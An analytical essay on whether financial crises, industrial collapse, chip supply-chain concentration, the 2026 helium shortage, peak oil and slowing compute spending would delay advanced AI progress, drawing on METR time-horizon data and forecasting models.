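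There are two reasons for caution about these losses. First, Cerra and Saxena found that people tend to be too optimistic about growth before financial crises. If a boom was unsustainable, extending its trend exaggerates the loss from the crisis. Second, Kurzweil's main example, the Great Depression, came long before the period that the 2017 update covers. Field believes that by 1941 the US economy could produce far more than in 1929. The Depression may therefore be a real but unusual case of catching up, and Kurzweil was wrong to treat it as the rule.

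If a banking crisis leaves an economy permanently 10 per cent smaller than it would have been, and the economy then grows at 2 per cent a year, it will reach any given size about five years late. A Singularity that begins once the economy is big enough, as in Hanson's simplest explanation of growth jumps, would be delayed by the same five years. If the Singularity depends instead on spending on computing, and this normally doubles every five years, a permanent 10 per cent cut delays any given level of yearly spending by only about nine months. Lasting losses of the usual size are therefore a reason to expect a delay, but not a very long one.

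### Why research survived in some places

In the 1930s, American research depended heavily on large companies with money of their own. In *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, Nanda and Nicholas (2014) found that companies innovated less where banks were in trouble. But many of the firms that did the most research were in counties with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital, which limited the damage nationally. According to Field, RCA, AT&T, IBM, DuPont and General Electric were all profitable again well before the US entered the war. They could keep their laboratories open and hire people who had failed on their own, and they knew that customers would eventually return.

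Russia had few companies like that. Even in 2010, by the National Academies' figures, the government paid for 70 per cent of Russian research and industry for 25 per cent, while in the United States the government paid for 27 per cent and industry for 67 per cent. When the Russian government ran out of money, nobody else could pay for most of the research. State funding can protect research well, as it did for computing in the war, but only while the state can pay and wants the results. Within a few years, Russian science lost its main source of demand when the Cold War ended and its main source of money when the economy collapsed.

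The survival of industry also mattered. An American chemist in 1933 could still order instruments and reagents, and a company with a new product could find an idle factory to make it in. None of these cases was an industrial collapse, because none involved the loss of electricity or of manufacturing in general. The progress made in the 1930s therefore doesn't show that technology would also advance during an industrial collapse.

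While Russian research shrank, other countries kept making scientific discoveries and better computers, and many Russian scientists continued their work abroad. Once Russians could afford it, they bought machines that incorporated the progress they had missed. If a depression had hit every leading country at once, they would have had to wait for those countries to recover too.

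## Does building advanced AI need a working industrial economy?

At present nobody can make the chips that advanced AI runs on without heavy industry, international trade and a great deal of money. Training a leading system takes many thousands of these chips, running in a data centre for weeks or months. Miners and chemical companies supply the materials for the chips. Specialist firms build the machines that print circuits onto discs of silicon, called wafers. Fabrication plants, or fabs, use those machines to make the chips that calculate, and other plants make the memory chips that sit beside them. Builders install the chips in data centres, and power companies supply the electricity. Every step needs skilled staff, and investors willing to wait years for a return. If any step fails and nobody can replace it, the supply of new chips stops.

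Chips already in data centres would keep working as long as their owners could find electricity, cooling and spare parts. So a break in the chip supply chain would stop compute from growing well before it made compute shrink.

### How concentrated is the supply chain?

The hardest thing to replace is probably the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). It makes very few. ASML sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In all of 2025 it shipped 48, only four more than in 2024, as Tom's Hardware reported earlier.

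Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028, for a total of 69 per cent. ASML still expects demand to exceed supply in both years, so it has a strong incentive to grow faster. A newcomer would need much longer to add capacity, since ASML shipped its first prototype EUV machines in 2006 and phones with chips made on such machines went on sale only in 2019.

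ASML's suppliers also limit how fast it can expand. heise online's *Memory manufacturers account for most of ASML's revenue* says ASML can raise output only gradually because it depends heavily on the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf. Zeiss is its only source of the mirrors and lenses that focus the light. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* reports 5,100 suppliers.

Some of the materials come from very few countries. China refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that ASML needs for its machines, and new refineries elsewhere take years to build. When China restricted exports in October 2025, an ASML executive said the company had secured the materials it needed for "the next couple of months", according to The Edge Singapore. That would be enough to get through a delayed shipment, but it would not make up for the loss of a mining industry.

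The production of advanced chips is almost as concentrated as the production of EUV machines. By the usual estimates, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, which perform calculations, and it makes most of them in Taiwan. Replacing a fab takes years, even for an experienced builder. TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. It announced a delay, which it blamed on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. People learn much of this work on the job, so a country that loses its fabs for long enough also loses the people who can run them.

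Memory comes mainly from South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's supply, according to the research firm GlobalData, quoted in IT-Online's *Hormuz a tech chokepoint that heightens semiconductor, AI infrastructure risks* (2026). New memory plants also take years to build, and their owners have to queue for many of the same machines as TSMC. Memory makers accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

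Data centres are much quicker to build. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI filled an empty factory in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in about four months. A few American companies own much of the world's AI computing capacity, but plenty of other firms could build a data centre if they had the chips and the power. Every industrial country can generate electricity, though the equipment has become scarce. Three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) make most of the world's large gas turbines and have years of orders to fill. In 2025 buyers of large transformers commonly waited two to four years.

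All this shows that the supply of AI chips is fragile, but not that it rises and falls with the economy. An earthquake in Taiwan could stop chip production during a boom. In a depression, governments might find it easier to rescue a few indispensable companies than an industry of thousands of small ones.

### The helium shortage of 2026

A war recently cut off a large part of the world's supply of helium, which chipmakers can't do without. They use it for cooling, finding leaks and flushing out toxic residues. Qatar had been producing about 30 per cent of the world's helium. In March 2026 Iran struck Qatar's largest natural gas plant, and the fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026) reported that the damaged production lines could take years to rebuild and that the war had stranded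 about 200 special helium containers. Taiwan was especially exposed because, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026), it bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier.

Many people in the industry expected serious trouble. GlobalData warned that a shortage of such gases could do damage faster than a rise in oil prices and be harder to manage. Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026) quotes a supply-chain consultant who said that companies could do little except slow production and save helium for their most important products. If the shortage continued, he said, they might have to stop making chips.

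CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) reported that helium was still scarce seven months after the strikes. But Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported in November that the chemist Sophia Hayes had not heard of any company shutting down a plant. SK Hynix had said early in the war that it had plenty of helium in stock and several sources. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller firm in Minnesota, said that one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries. ASML had just had its best quarter ever.

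Some chipmakers coped with the helium shortage by changing suppliers. *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026) describes a broad move from Qatari to American helium. Chipmakers can also outbid hospitals, laboratories and sellers of party balloons, because helium makes up a tiny part of the cost of an advanced chip. Most of the shortage then falls on those other users. Chipmakers didn't cope by finding a substitute. A physicist told Marketplace that neon could do the job but might cost 10,000 times as much.

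The warnings therefore seem to have exaggerated how easily the loss of one input stops production. One chemist's impression is limited evidence, though, and an executive at VAT, a Swiss company that makes components for the chip industry, said in March that the shortage was already affecting production at his firm and others. Chipmakers got through the shortage because 70 per cent of the supply remained, ships could still carry it, and the companies could afford it. An industrial collapse, however, could remove all three advantages at once.

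### Peak oil and the end of research

Peak-oil writers expected that kind of general loss, with less energy for everything rather than a shortage of one gas. Reid-Bowen (2014), in *Contesting Capitalist Sorcery*, explains that these writers regard modern civilisation as a single global system, so its collapse would affect every country. Russians in the 1990s could import better computers than their own industry made, but in a global collapse nobody would be selling them.

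In Resilience's *Salvaging Science* (2011), the American author John Michael Greer argues that hardly any of today's institutional science will survive as energy declines, though he hopes amateurs will keep some of it alive. He says that scientific research was necessary for industrial society but not sufficient, because people also needed cheap energy to put their discoveries to use. He gives the example of the Romans, who knew about the steam turbine but did nothing with it because they had already committed all their fuel to other purposes. He also thinks that the more energy a society has per person, the more specialised occupations it can support, so as energy declines, people have to give up specialised work and do more for themselves. Research is extremely specialised, and it keeps getting more expensive. Greer points out that Darwin's contemporaries could make great discoveries with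 equipment cruder than a modern classroom's, while the next advances in particle physics needed a machine costing about $5.5 billion.

Greer's more general theory, in *How Civilizations Fall* (2005), is that a society declines when it produces too little to maintain its buildings, machines and other capital. If it has also used up essential resources, the decline can become self-reinforcing, because each loss of capital reduces production further. Chipmaking looks vulnerable to this process, since its machines need constant servicing and parts that only a few firms make.

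However, Greer expects the decline to be slow. His early essay *The long road down*, on Resilience, suggests that the United States might take two more centuries to become an agrarian society again. That leaves plenty of time for a Singularity in 2045, unless the energy shortage ends research early in the decline. The blog post *Singularity Party Pooper* (2011) compares Greer's timetable with Kurzweil's and points out that they cover the same years. Its author thinks that limits on water, soil and energy are bound to affect how much labour and material goes into improving computers, but doesn't claim to know whether the Singularity or the collapse would come first. A later book chapter, *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, similarly argues that Kurzweil and others greatly underestimate how much technology depends on a healthy biosphere.

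Greer's case for an energy shortage rests on net energy, the energy left over after subtracting what people spent to obtain it. In *The Fall and Rise of Peak Oil*, a more recent essay, he says that a century ago American oil companies used the equivalent of about one barrel in 300 to drill, refine and transport their oil. He puts the figure for most of today's oil at between one barrel in 40 and one in 10. If producers get R barrels for every barrel they use, the share left for everyone else is

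net share = 1 − 1/R

The share of the oil left over is 99.7 per cent when R is 300, 97.5 per cent when R is 40, and 90 per cent when R is 10. So even on Greer's most pessimistic figure, society has lost about a tenth of the energy in each barrel, and producers could make up for it by pumping 11 per cent more. The losses become severe only when R gets much lower. The share left over falls to 80 per cent when R is 5 and to half when R is 2.

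Greer would reply that poor wells also take more capital and labour, and that the same is increasingly true of many other resources. He compares the result to a household whose bills keep rising while its income stays the same. That may well be true, but such a household chooses what to give up. For AI research to go early, people would have to give it up before foreign holidays and large cars, and Greer's correlation between energy and specialised jobs can't show that they would.

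### Staniford's reply, and what happened to oil

The computer scientist Stuart Staniford, who wrote the Early Warning blog, took peak oil more seriously than the financial crisis, because a shortage of oil, unlike a debt, is a physical constraint. But he thought rich societies wasted so much that they could cope with having less oil. They would need to use it a few per cent more efficiently each year, as they had in the late 1970s and early 1980s. People could ride scooters to work and hold meetings by video, and the price of petrol would rise until they did.

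In the longer run, Staniford expected wind, solar and nuclear power to replace fossil fuels. Greer's prediction that people would eventually be left with much the same energy sources as the Romans leaves out solar panels and reactors. Staniford also pointed out that machines can turn sunlight into work more efficiently than people can. People get their energy from crops, which typically store around one per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, while an ordinary solar panel converts about 20 per cent into electricity. A society short of energy might therefore have reason to automate more, as in his example of the security guard whose robot replacement needs no oil.

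A more recent discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*, addresses a similar question about energy decline. The person asking says that data centres need oil even if they run on other energy, because miners and shippers use oil to supply the materials. A commenter replies that oil is mainly a transport fuel and that power stations rarely burn it, so anyone worried about electricity should look at coal and gas instead. The commenter puts humanity's total energy use at under 20 terawatts, compared with about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight and 424 terawatts of wind. People could capture only a small part of that sunlight and wind, but they wouldn't need more.

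Getting the power to where people need it is harder. The commenter reports that the world added 632 gigawatts of generating capacity in one year, only 47 of them non-renewable, but that new projects wait a long time to connect to the grid. An entirely renewable grid would still be very expensive in places without much hydroelectric or geothermal power. On this view, the transition is physically possible but depends on whether governments and companies manage it competently.

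In *I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony* (2026), the podcaster KMO explains that he believed in the Singularity until he learned about peak oil in 2007. He had heard that conventional oil production had peaked in 2005. Kurzweil did not expect AI to match human intelligence until the late 2020s, and KMO couldn't believe that industrial research would last another twenty years. The 2008 financial crisis seemed to confirm his doubts.

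KMO still thinks the claim about conventional oil was right. But fracking, which extracts oil from rock that ordinary wells can't get it from, then produced a glut. He notes that oil cost $91 a barrel in 2026, even with the Strait of Hormuz blockaded. In July 2006 it cost $75, or about $123 in 2026 money, so the real price had fallen by roughly a quarter. Meanwhile, AI improved so much that he began using the word "Singularity" again.

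His experience is good evidence against the forecast that industry would collapse soon after conventional oil peaked. It isn't evidence about whether AI could advance after such a collapse, because none happened. Believers in the Singularity and peak-oil writers can agree that AI needs industry and disagree only about whether industry will last.

Industry could also fail because of human behavior rather than geology. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes progress as a few fragile victories that human stupidity and greed could undo, this time on a planetary scale. Staniford, too, worried less about running short of oil than about countries fighting over it. A war caused the helium shortage of 2026, while plenty of gas remained in the ground.

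### Could a small protected sector carry on?

AI developers don't need the whole economy. A chip factory can operate without holiday flights or furniture sales, for example. If most of the economy collapsed, a government or a group of rich companies might keep the necessary industries going. I think this is the best reply to the dependency argument.

Even a much smaller world economy could bear the cost of building advanced AI. According to the Financial Times, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI. That is about 0.6 per cent of world output, which is around $120 trillion a year. If world output halved and the companies somehow spent the same amount, the share would be 1.2 per cent. If output fell by four-fifths, it would be 3 per cent, slightly more than the share the world now spends on its armed forces. Greer's example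 of ruinously expensive science, the $5.5 billion particle accelerator, cost about as much as these companies planned to spend every three days.

(The four companies pay for much of this out of their sales of advertising, software and cloud services, which would fall in a depression. A government might have to take over the bill.)

Poor and isolated countries have kept advanced weapons programmes going through famine and severe economic decline. In China, tens of millions of people died in the famine of 1959–1961, and in 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew the experts helping with the Chinese nuclear programme. China still tested its first atomic bomb in 1964. North Korea's economy shrank severely in the 1990s, and a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people or more. The country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2017, despite years of international sanctions, it tested a missile that could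 probably reach the United States.

Both governments valued the weapons above almost everything else, and they could take resources from a population that had no say. A government that believed AI would decide the next war might do the same. These cases show that a national economic disaster need not stop an advanced project if the state is determined enough.

### Why chips may be harder to protect than bombs

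An atomic bomb is much easier to make in isolation than advanced AI. The one that destroyed Nagasaki contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and American engineers designed it without modern electronic computers. A country that can make a few dozen such bombs has most of what it wants from a nuclear programme, even if its reactors are old-fashioned. An AI programme needs huge numbers of chips, and it falls behind if they are many years out of date. North Korea's entire annual output of roughly $30 billion might just pay for a single leading-edge chip factory. Even its nuclear weapons programme wasn't completely isolated. The network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan helped North Korea enrich uranium, and the country based its early missiles on Soviet ones.

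Chips also depend on far more suppliers. Suppose that 100 of ASML's 5,100 suppliers each make something that nobody else can, and that each has a 99 per cent chance of surviving a collapse. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 100 survive is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If a rescue programme raised each supplier's chance to 99.9 per cent, the chance that all survive would be about 90 per cent. The example is invented, but it illustrates why the rescuers would have to know which suppliers are indispensable. They may overlook a firm that makes one valve in a small town until it has closed.

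No single government controls all of those firms. The companies that planned to spend the $725 billion are American, but the United States accounted for only 13 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 63 per cent for Taiwan and South Korea together. The US government could subsidise fabs in Arizona, but it could not order Zeiss to keep making mirrors or stop China from cutting off rare earths. Governments would have to cooperate at a time when each was under pressure to keep scarce goods at home.

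Some materials are also available only because other industries are large. Helium, for example, is a by-product of natural gas processing. If demand for gas collapsed, much less helium would be available, and chipmakers could restore the supply only by paying for gas that nobody wanted. A protected chip sector would therefore have to include part of the gas industry, as well as the shipyards, roads and power stations that its suppliers use.

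The usual economic argument is that chipmakers need large markets because they have large fixed costs, which don't fall when they sell less. The cost of each unit is

cost per unit = F/n + v

where F is the fixed cost, n is the number of units and v is what each additional unit costs to make. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 and sold 535 machines, or about €9 million of research per machine. If it sold a tenth as many and did the same research, the figure would be about €88 million. Fabs have the same problem. Suppose one costs $20 billion, lasts five years and processes 360,000 wafers a year. The construction cost comes to about $11,000 a wafer, and at a tenth of the volume it would be about $111,000.

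Costs like these would ruin a company that made chips for cheap phones, but a maker of AI chips could absorb them more easily. A wafer yields perhaps 40 to 60 of the largest AI chips, so the extra $100,000 per wafer would add only about $1,700 to $2,500 to the cost of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Suppliers' costs would rise in similar ways, but a government that badly wanted the chips could probably afford them. Fixed costs are therefore a weaker objection to the protected sector than the number of suppliers and countries involved. They would hinder progress more than production, because chipmakers have had to keep expanding their research to improve chips at the usual rate, and a protected sector might only be able to keep making the same chips.

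China, which has had to develop its chip industry under an embargo, is the closest thing to a test of whether a country can make advanced chips alone. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine there. The Dutch government licensed one sale in 2018, but under American pressure it did not renew the licence the next year. By 2023, Chinese chipmakers could still make the kind of chips TSMC had first mass-produced in 2018, using older machines in a slower and more expensive process. Doing so took one of the world's two largest economies, heavy state support and a great deal of foreign equipment. Even in the third quarter of 2026, Chinese customers accounted for 23 per cent of ASML's equipment sales. If China still needs that much from abroad, a smaller country in a collapsing world economy would have little hope of making advanced chips alone.

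In a depression, most of the suppliers would still exist and would want the orders, so a protected sector might well succeed. After an industrial collapse, the sector's owners would have to keep a large part of the industry of three continents running. Protecting the data centres they already had would be much easier. A large data centre needs about as much electricity as a big power station produces, a modest staff and a stock of spare parts. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, about half would still work after six or seven years, so AI research might continue on old chips even if nobody had yet restarted the fabs.

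## How much does AI progress slow when spending on computing slows?

Spending on AI chips could slow sharply even if every chip factory stayed open. The most detailed estimate of what would follow is in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which concludes that if the compute used in AI research grew half as fast, the time horizon of the best AI systems would also grow half as fast.

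METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, devised the time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. They then estimated each system's horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes 50 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024.

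Compute grew exponentially over the same years. The question is how much of the progress would have happened without that growth.

### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start with training compute, C, and multiply it by algorithmic efficiency, A, because better algorithms make the same compute go further. Researchers call the product "effective compute", and the time horizon, Y, depends on it:

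Y = F(A · C)

F can be almost any smooth function, but Whitfill and colleagues argue that it is a power law. In that case, a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, and

growth rate of Y = γ · (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

The elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, γ, is estimated at about 0.45. This means that doubling training compute with the same algorithms lengthens the horizon by about 37 per cent.

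They then need to explain why algorithms improve. Developers test new ideas by running experiments, which also take compute. Whitfill and colleagues call this experimental compute E, and use a standard equation from the economics of research:

growth rate of A = k · E^λ / A^β

where k, λ and β are positive constants. More experiments make algorithms improve faster, but the better the algorithms already are, the harder it is to improve them further. Chipmakers had the same problem with Moore's law.

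If E grows at a steady rate, A settles at a steady rate too. When A falls behind, E^λ/A^β rises and algorithms improve faster. When A gets ahead, the ratio falls and they improve more slowly. The ratio is constant only when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · growth rate of E

If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the whole model reduces to one line:

growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

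Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues put λ/β at about 0.95, which makes γ · (1 + λ/β) about 0.89. The horizon should then grow nearly as fast as compute, as it did in OpenAI's data for 2018–2025.

That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two things that grow exponentially have growth rates in a fixed ratio, whatever the cause. The past data could look the same if better algorithms had come at a steady rate from researchers who needed no more compute than before. In that case, halving the growth of compute would affect only the gains from larger training runs, and the horizon's growth would fall by about a quarter instead of a half.

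Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which algorithmic progress depends on both researchers and experimental compute. Researchers get two-thirds of the weight, but they account for little of the growth because OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. In this version, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent. A company short of money would probably also hire fewer people, which would bring the figure back towards 50 per cent.

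### The Llama and Qwen test

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether the time horizon follows a power law in training compute. They needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms, so they used several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They mostly estimated the time horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they had direct measurements from METR's tasks, though these were less careful than METR's usual ones.

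Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. If F is a power law, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give straight lines with the same slope. They let each model family start from a different level on each benchmark, then fitted a single slope to all the points. This slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

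The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which gave the larger models less data relative to their size. Developers of the models in METR's sample probably kept the ratio of data to model size closer to constant. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, R² rose to 0.949. A curve that allowed for diminishing returns fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

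This is decent evidence that larger training runs lengthen the horizon predictably, although two families are not many. The test deliberately held algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence that better algorithms depend on experimental compute. The claim that the two growth rates are proportional depends on both relationships.

There is also a simple reason to expect a power law. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) takes it from theoretical work by Sinha and colleagues. Suppose a task has n steps and an AI system has a chance ε of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, then

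chance of success = (1 − ε)^n

An AI that makes mistakes on 1 per cent of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task without a mistake. Halving the error rate doubles that length to 138 steps. Error rates typically fall as a power law in compute. In real work, an AI that notices a mistake can often go back and fix it, but the example shows how small improvements in reliability can make an AI capable of much longer tasks.

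### How long would the delay be?

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. In the resulting forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

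AI systems would then reach 50 per cent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80 per cent reliability seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because AI systems reach 80 per cent reliability well after 50 per cent, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after growth in compute has slowed.

If training compute has diminishing returns, the delays are longer. In that version of the forecast, AI systems reach 50 per cent reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

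An example with round figures makes the arithmetic clearer. Suppose that the best AI systems have a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, and that we want to know when it will reach 167 hours, about a working month. That takes 3.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it gets there in about 13.5 months. If the growth of compute halves at the start, each doubling takes eight months and the horizon gets there in 27. The result depends heavily on the original pace:

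| Doubling time before the slowdown | Time to 167 hours at the old pace | Time if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 47 months |

The delay is as long as the original wait, so it is shorter when AI is improving quickly or is already close to the goal. A temporary slowdown also causes less delay. If compute grew at half its old rate for one year and then returned to that rate, the delay would be six months. If compute instead grew faster than usual after the slowdown and got back to its old trend, there would be almost no lasting delay, because in this model the horizon depends almost entirely on how much compute developers have at the time.

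OpenAI has announced larger plans since the projection. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If the company follows through, the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues describe should come later or be milder.

Spending can't grow at recent rates for very long. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. If the $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 grew at that rate for five more years, it would reach about $70 trillion, more than half of the world's present output. So growth in compute will probably slow within a few years even if the economy does well. A crash would bring this slowdown forward, but it wouldn't be responsible for delay that would have happened anyway.

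### When compute stops growing or shrinks

All these forecasts are about compute growing more slowly, but a collapse might stop its growth or reduce it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, say that companies may cut their investment sharply if it doesn't bring in revenue. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million each, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. Without continued investment, they write, this growth would slow substantially, and AI would have to rely more on better algorithms.

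The report includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which considers all four plausible. In one, AI progress stalls, and the possible causes include a significant drop in investment. AI systems in that scenario can quickly do a range of tasks in 2030 that take people hours, but not reliably. AI systems could already do many such tasks by late 2026, so the scenario now implies several years of little progress.

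Computing power would keep growing for a time after spending on chips levelled off, because new chips would arrive faster than old ones wore out. Suppose that purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year and chips last five years. The stock of chips would then be worth only about 1.65 years of purchases at the latest rate. If purchases stopped growing, the stock would rise to five years' worth, about three times as much, even if chips got no better.

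If compute stopped growing, progress would slow under the full equations, rather than stop as it would under the simple rule of proportionality, because researchers can still make discoveries with the compute they have. Suppose algorithms have been getting 3.5 times as efficient each year, and that β is 1, so that doubling their efficiency halves the rate at which the same experiments improve them. With flat compute, that rate would halve after about ten months. Over five years, algorithms would become about seven times as efficient and the horizon would grow about 2.5-fold, compared with about 380-fold if it doubled every seven months.

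Proportionality breaks down when compute shrinks, because it implies that AI would get worse. Researchers would still know their algorithms, and companies could still run the models they had already trained if they could pay for the electricity. But they could not train better models until more efficient algorithms made up for the lost compute. If training and experimental compute both halved, algorithms would have to become twice as efficient before a new model could match the old ones, which would take about a year and a half with the same figures as before and λ/β still at 0.95.

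These calculations leave out any research that AI does itself, which could make the slowdown much milder.

### Do better algorithms depend on more compute?

Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms are improving. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, but their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests and estimates a 5-fold gain a year with Llama models as the reference, or 4-fold with Llama 2. The intervals run from 2 to 10 and from 1 to 10 respectively, where 1 means no improvement. Bengio and colleagues give 2- to 6-fold.

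The estimates also don't tell us what would happen if compute stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly gains to get the growth of effective compute:

1.5 (better hardware) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (better algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold. If investment stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. That is 38 per cent slower on a logarithmic scale, the relevant scale for a power law. A horizon that had been doubling every four months would then double about every six and a half months.

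In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms would eventually slow down too. Physical compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year, instead of 3.75-fold, which is 69 per cent slower on a logarithmic scale. The horizon would then double about every thirteen months. So whether better algorithms need more compute makes a twofold difference to the pace of AI progress after investment stops growing. (Both calculations assume that chips continue to improve at the usual rate, which would be difficult if chipmakers also had to cut their research.)

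*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute. It attributes 88 per cent of past efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to two changes. Developers replaced an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, and later found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so some of what looks like algorithmic progress came from using existing ideas on a larger scale.

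That part of the progress would stop if training runs stopped getting larger, but not necessarily 88 per cent of all progress. A company with a large, fixed stock of chips could still adopt the next important idea and get whatever benefit it offers at that scale. The experiments that find the idea would also need compute, and the reconstruction of past gains doesn't measure how much.

Progress on existing compute would require many improvements in efficiency. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) considers a constant annual budget of physical resources and measures progress by a language model's excess error, which is its error in predicting text above the minimum that no model could avoid. It uses an exponent of 0.063 for the rate at which extra effective compute reduces this excess error. At that exponent, one doubling of effective compute reduces the excess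 error by only about 4 per cent, and halving it takes about sixteen doublings. With the yearly gains that Genewein and colleagues estimate, sixteen doublings would take about four and a half years if investment kept growing, and a little over seven if it did not.

### Faster progress since 2024

The case for proportionality relies on the time horizon growing at a constant rate, but more recent data suggest that its growth has sped up. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, about 2.4 times as fast as the original seven-month trend. Compute growth would have had to speed up just as much to explain this, for example from fivefold a year to almost fiftyfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles only every seven months.

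Part of the speed-up may come from how METR measures progress. On its older set of tasks, AI time horizons have doubled every 109 days since 2024. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best systems went through much of that easier range in 2024. Each doubling since then has required more improvement, so the easier range can't explain why the fast trend continued.

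Epoch AI finds that several measures of AI capability sped up at about the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. A developer that had spent 1 per cent of its training compute on reinforcement learning could increase that share tenfold without buying more chips, by moving 9 per cent of the compute from other training. A second tenfold increase would take all of its training compute. If moving compute to reinforcement learning explains most of the speed-up, the horizon should eventually go back to following total compute.

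The fast trend may also hold only for tasks with answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the trend with data on real research work inside OpenAI. The length of task that AI could do there with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If AI must get better at real research before it can bring about an intelligence explosion, and is improving slowly, the same slowdown in compute would cause a longer delay than METR's figures suggest.

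The strongest evidence that AI progress is not proportional to spending on computing comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's Claude models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

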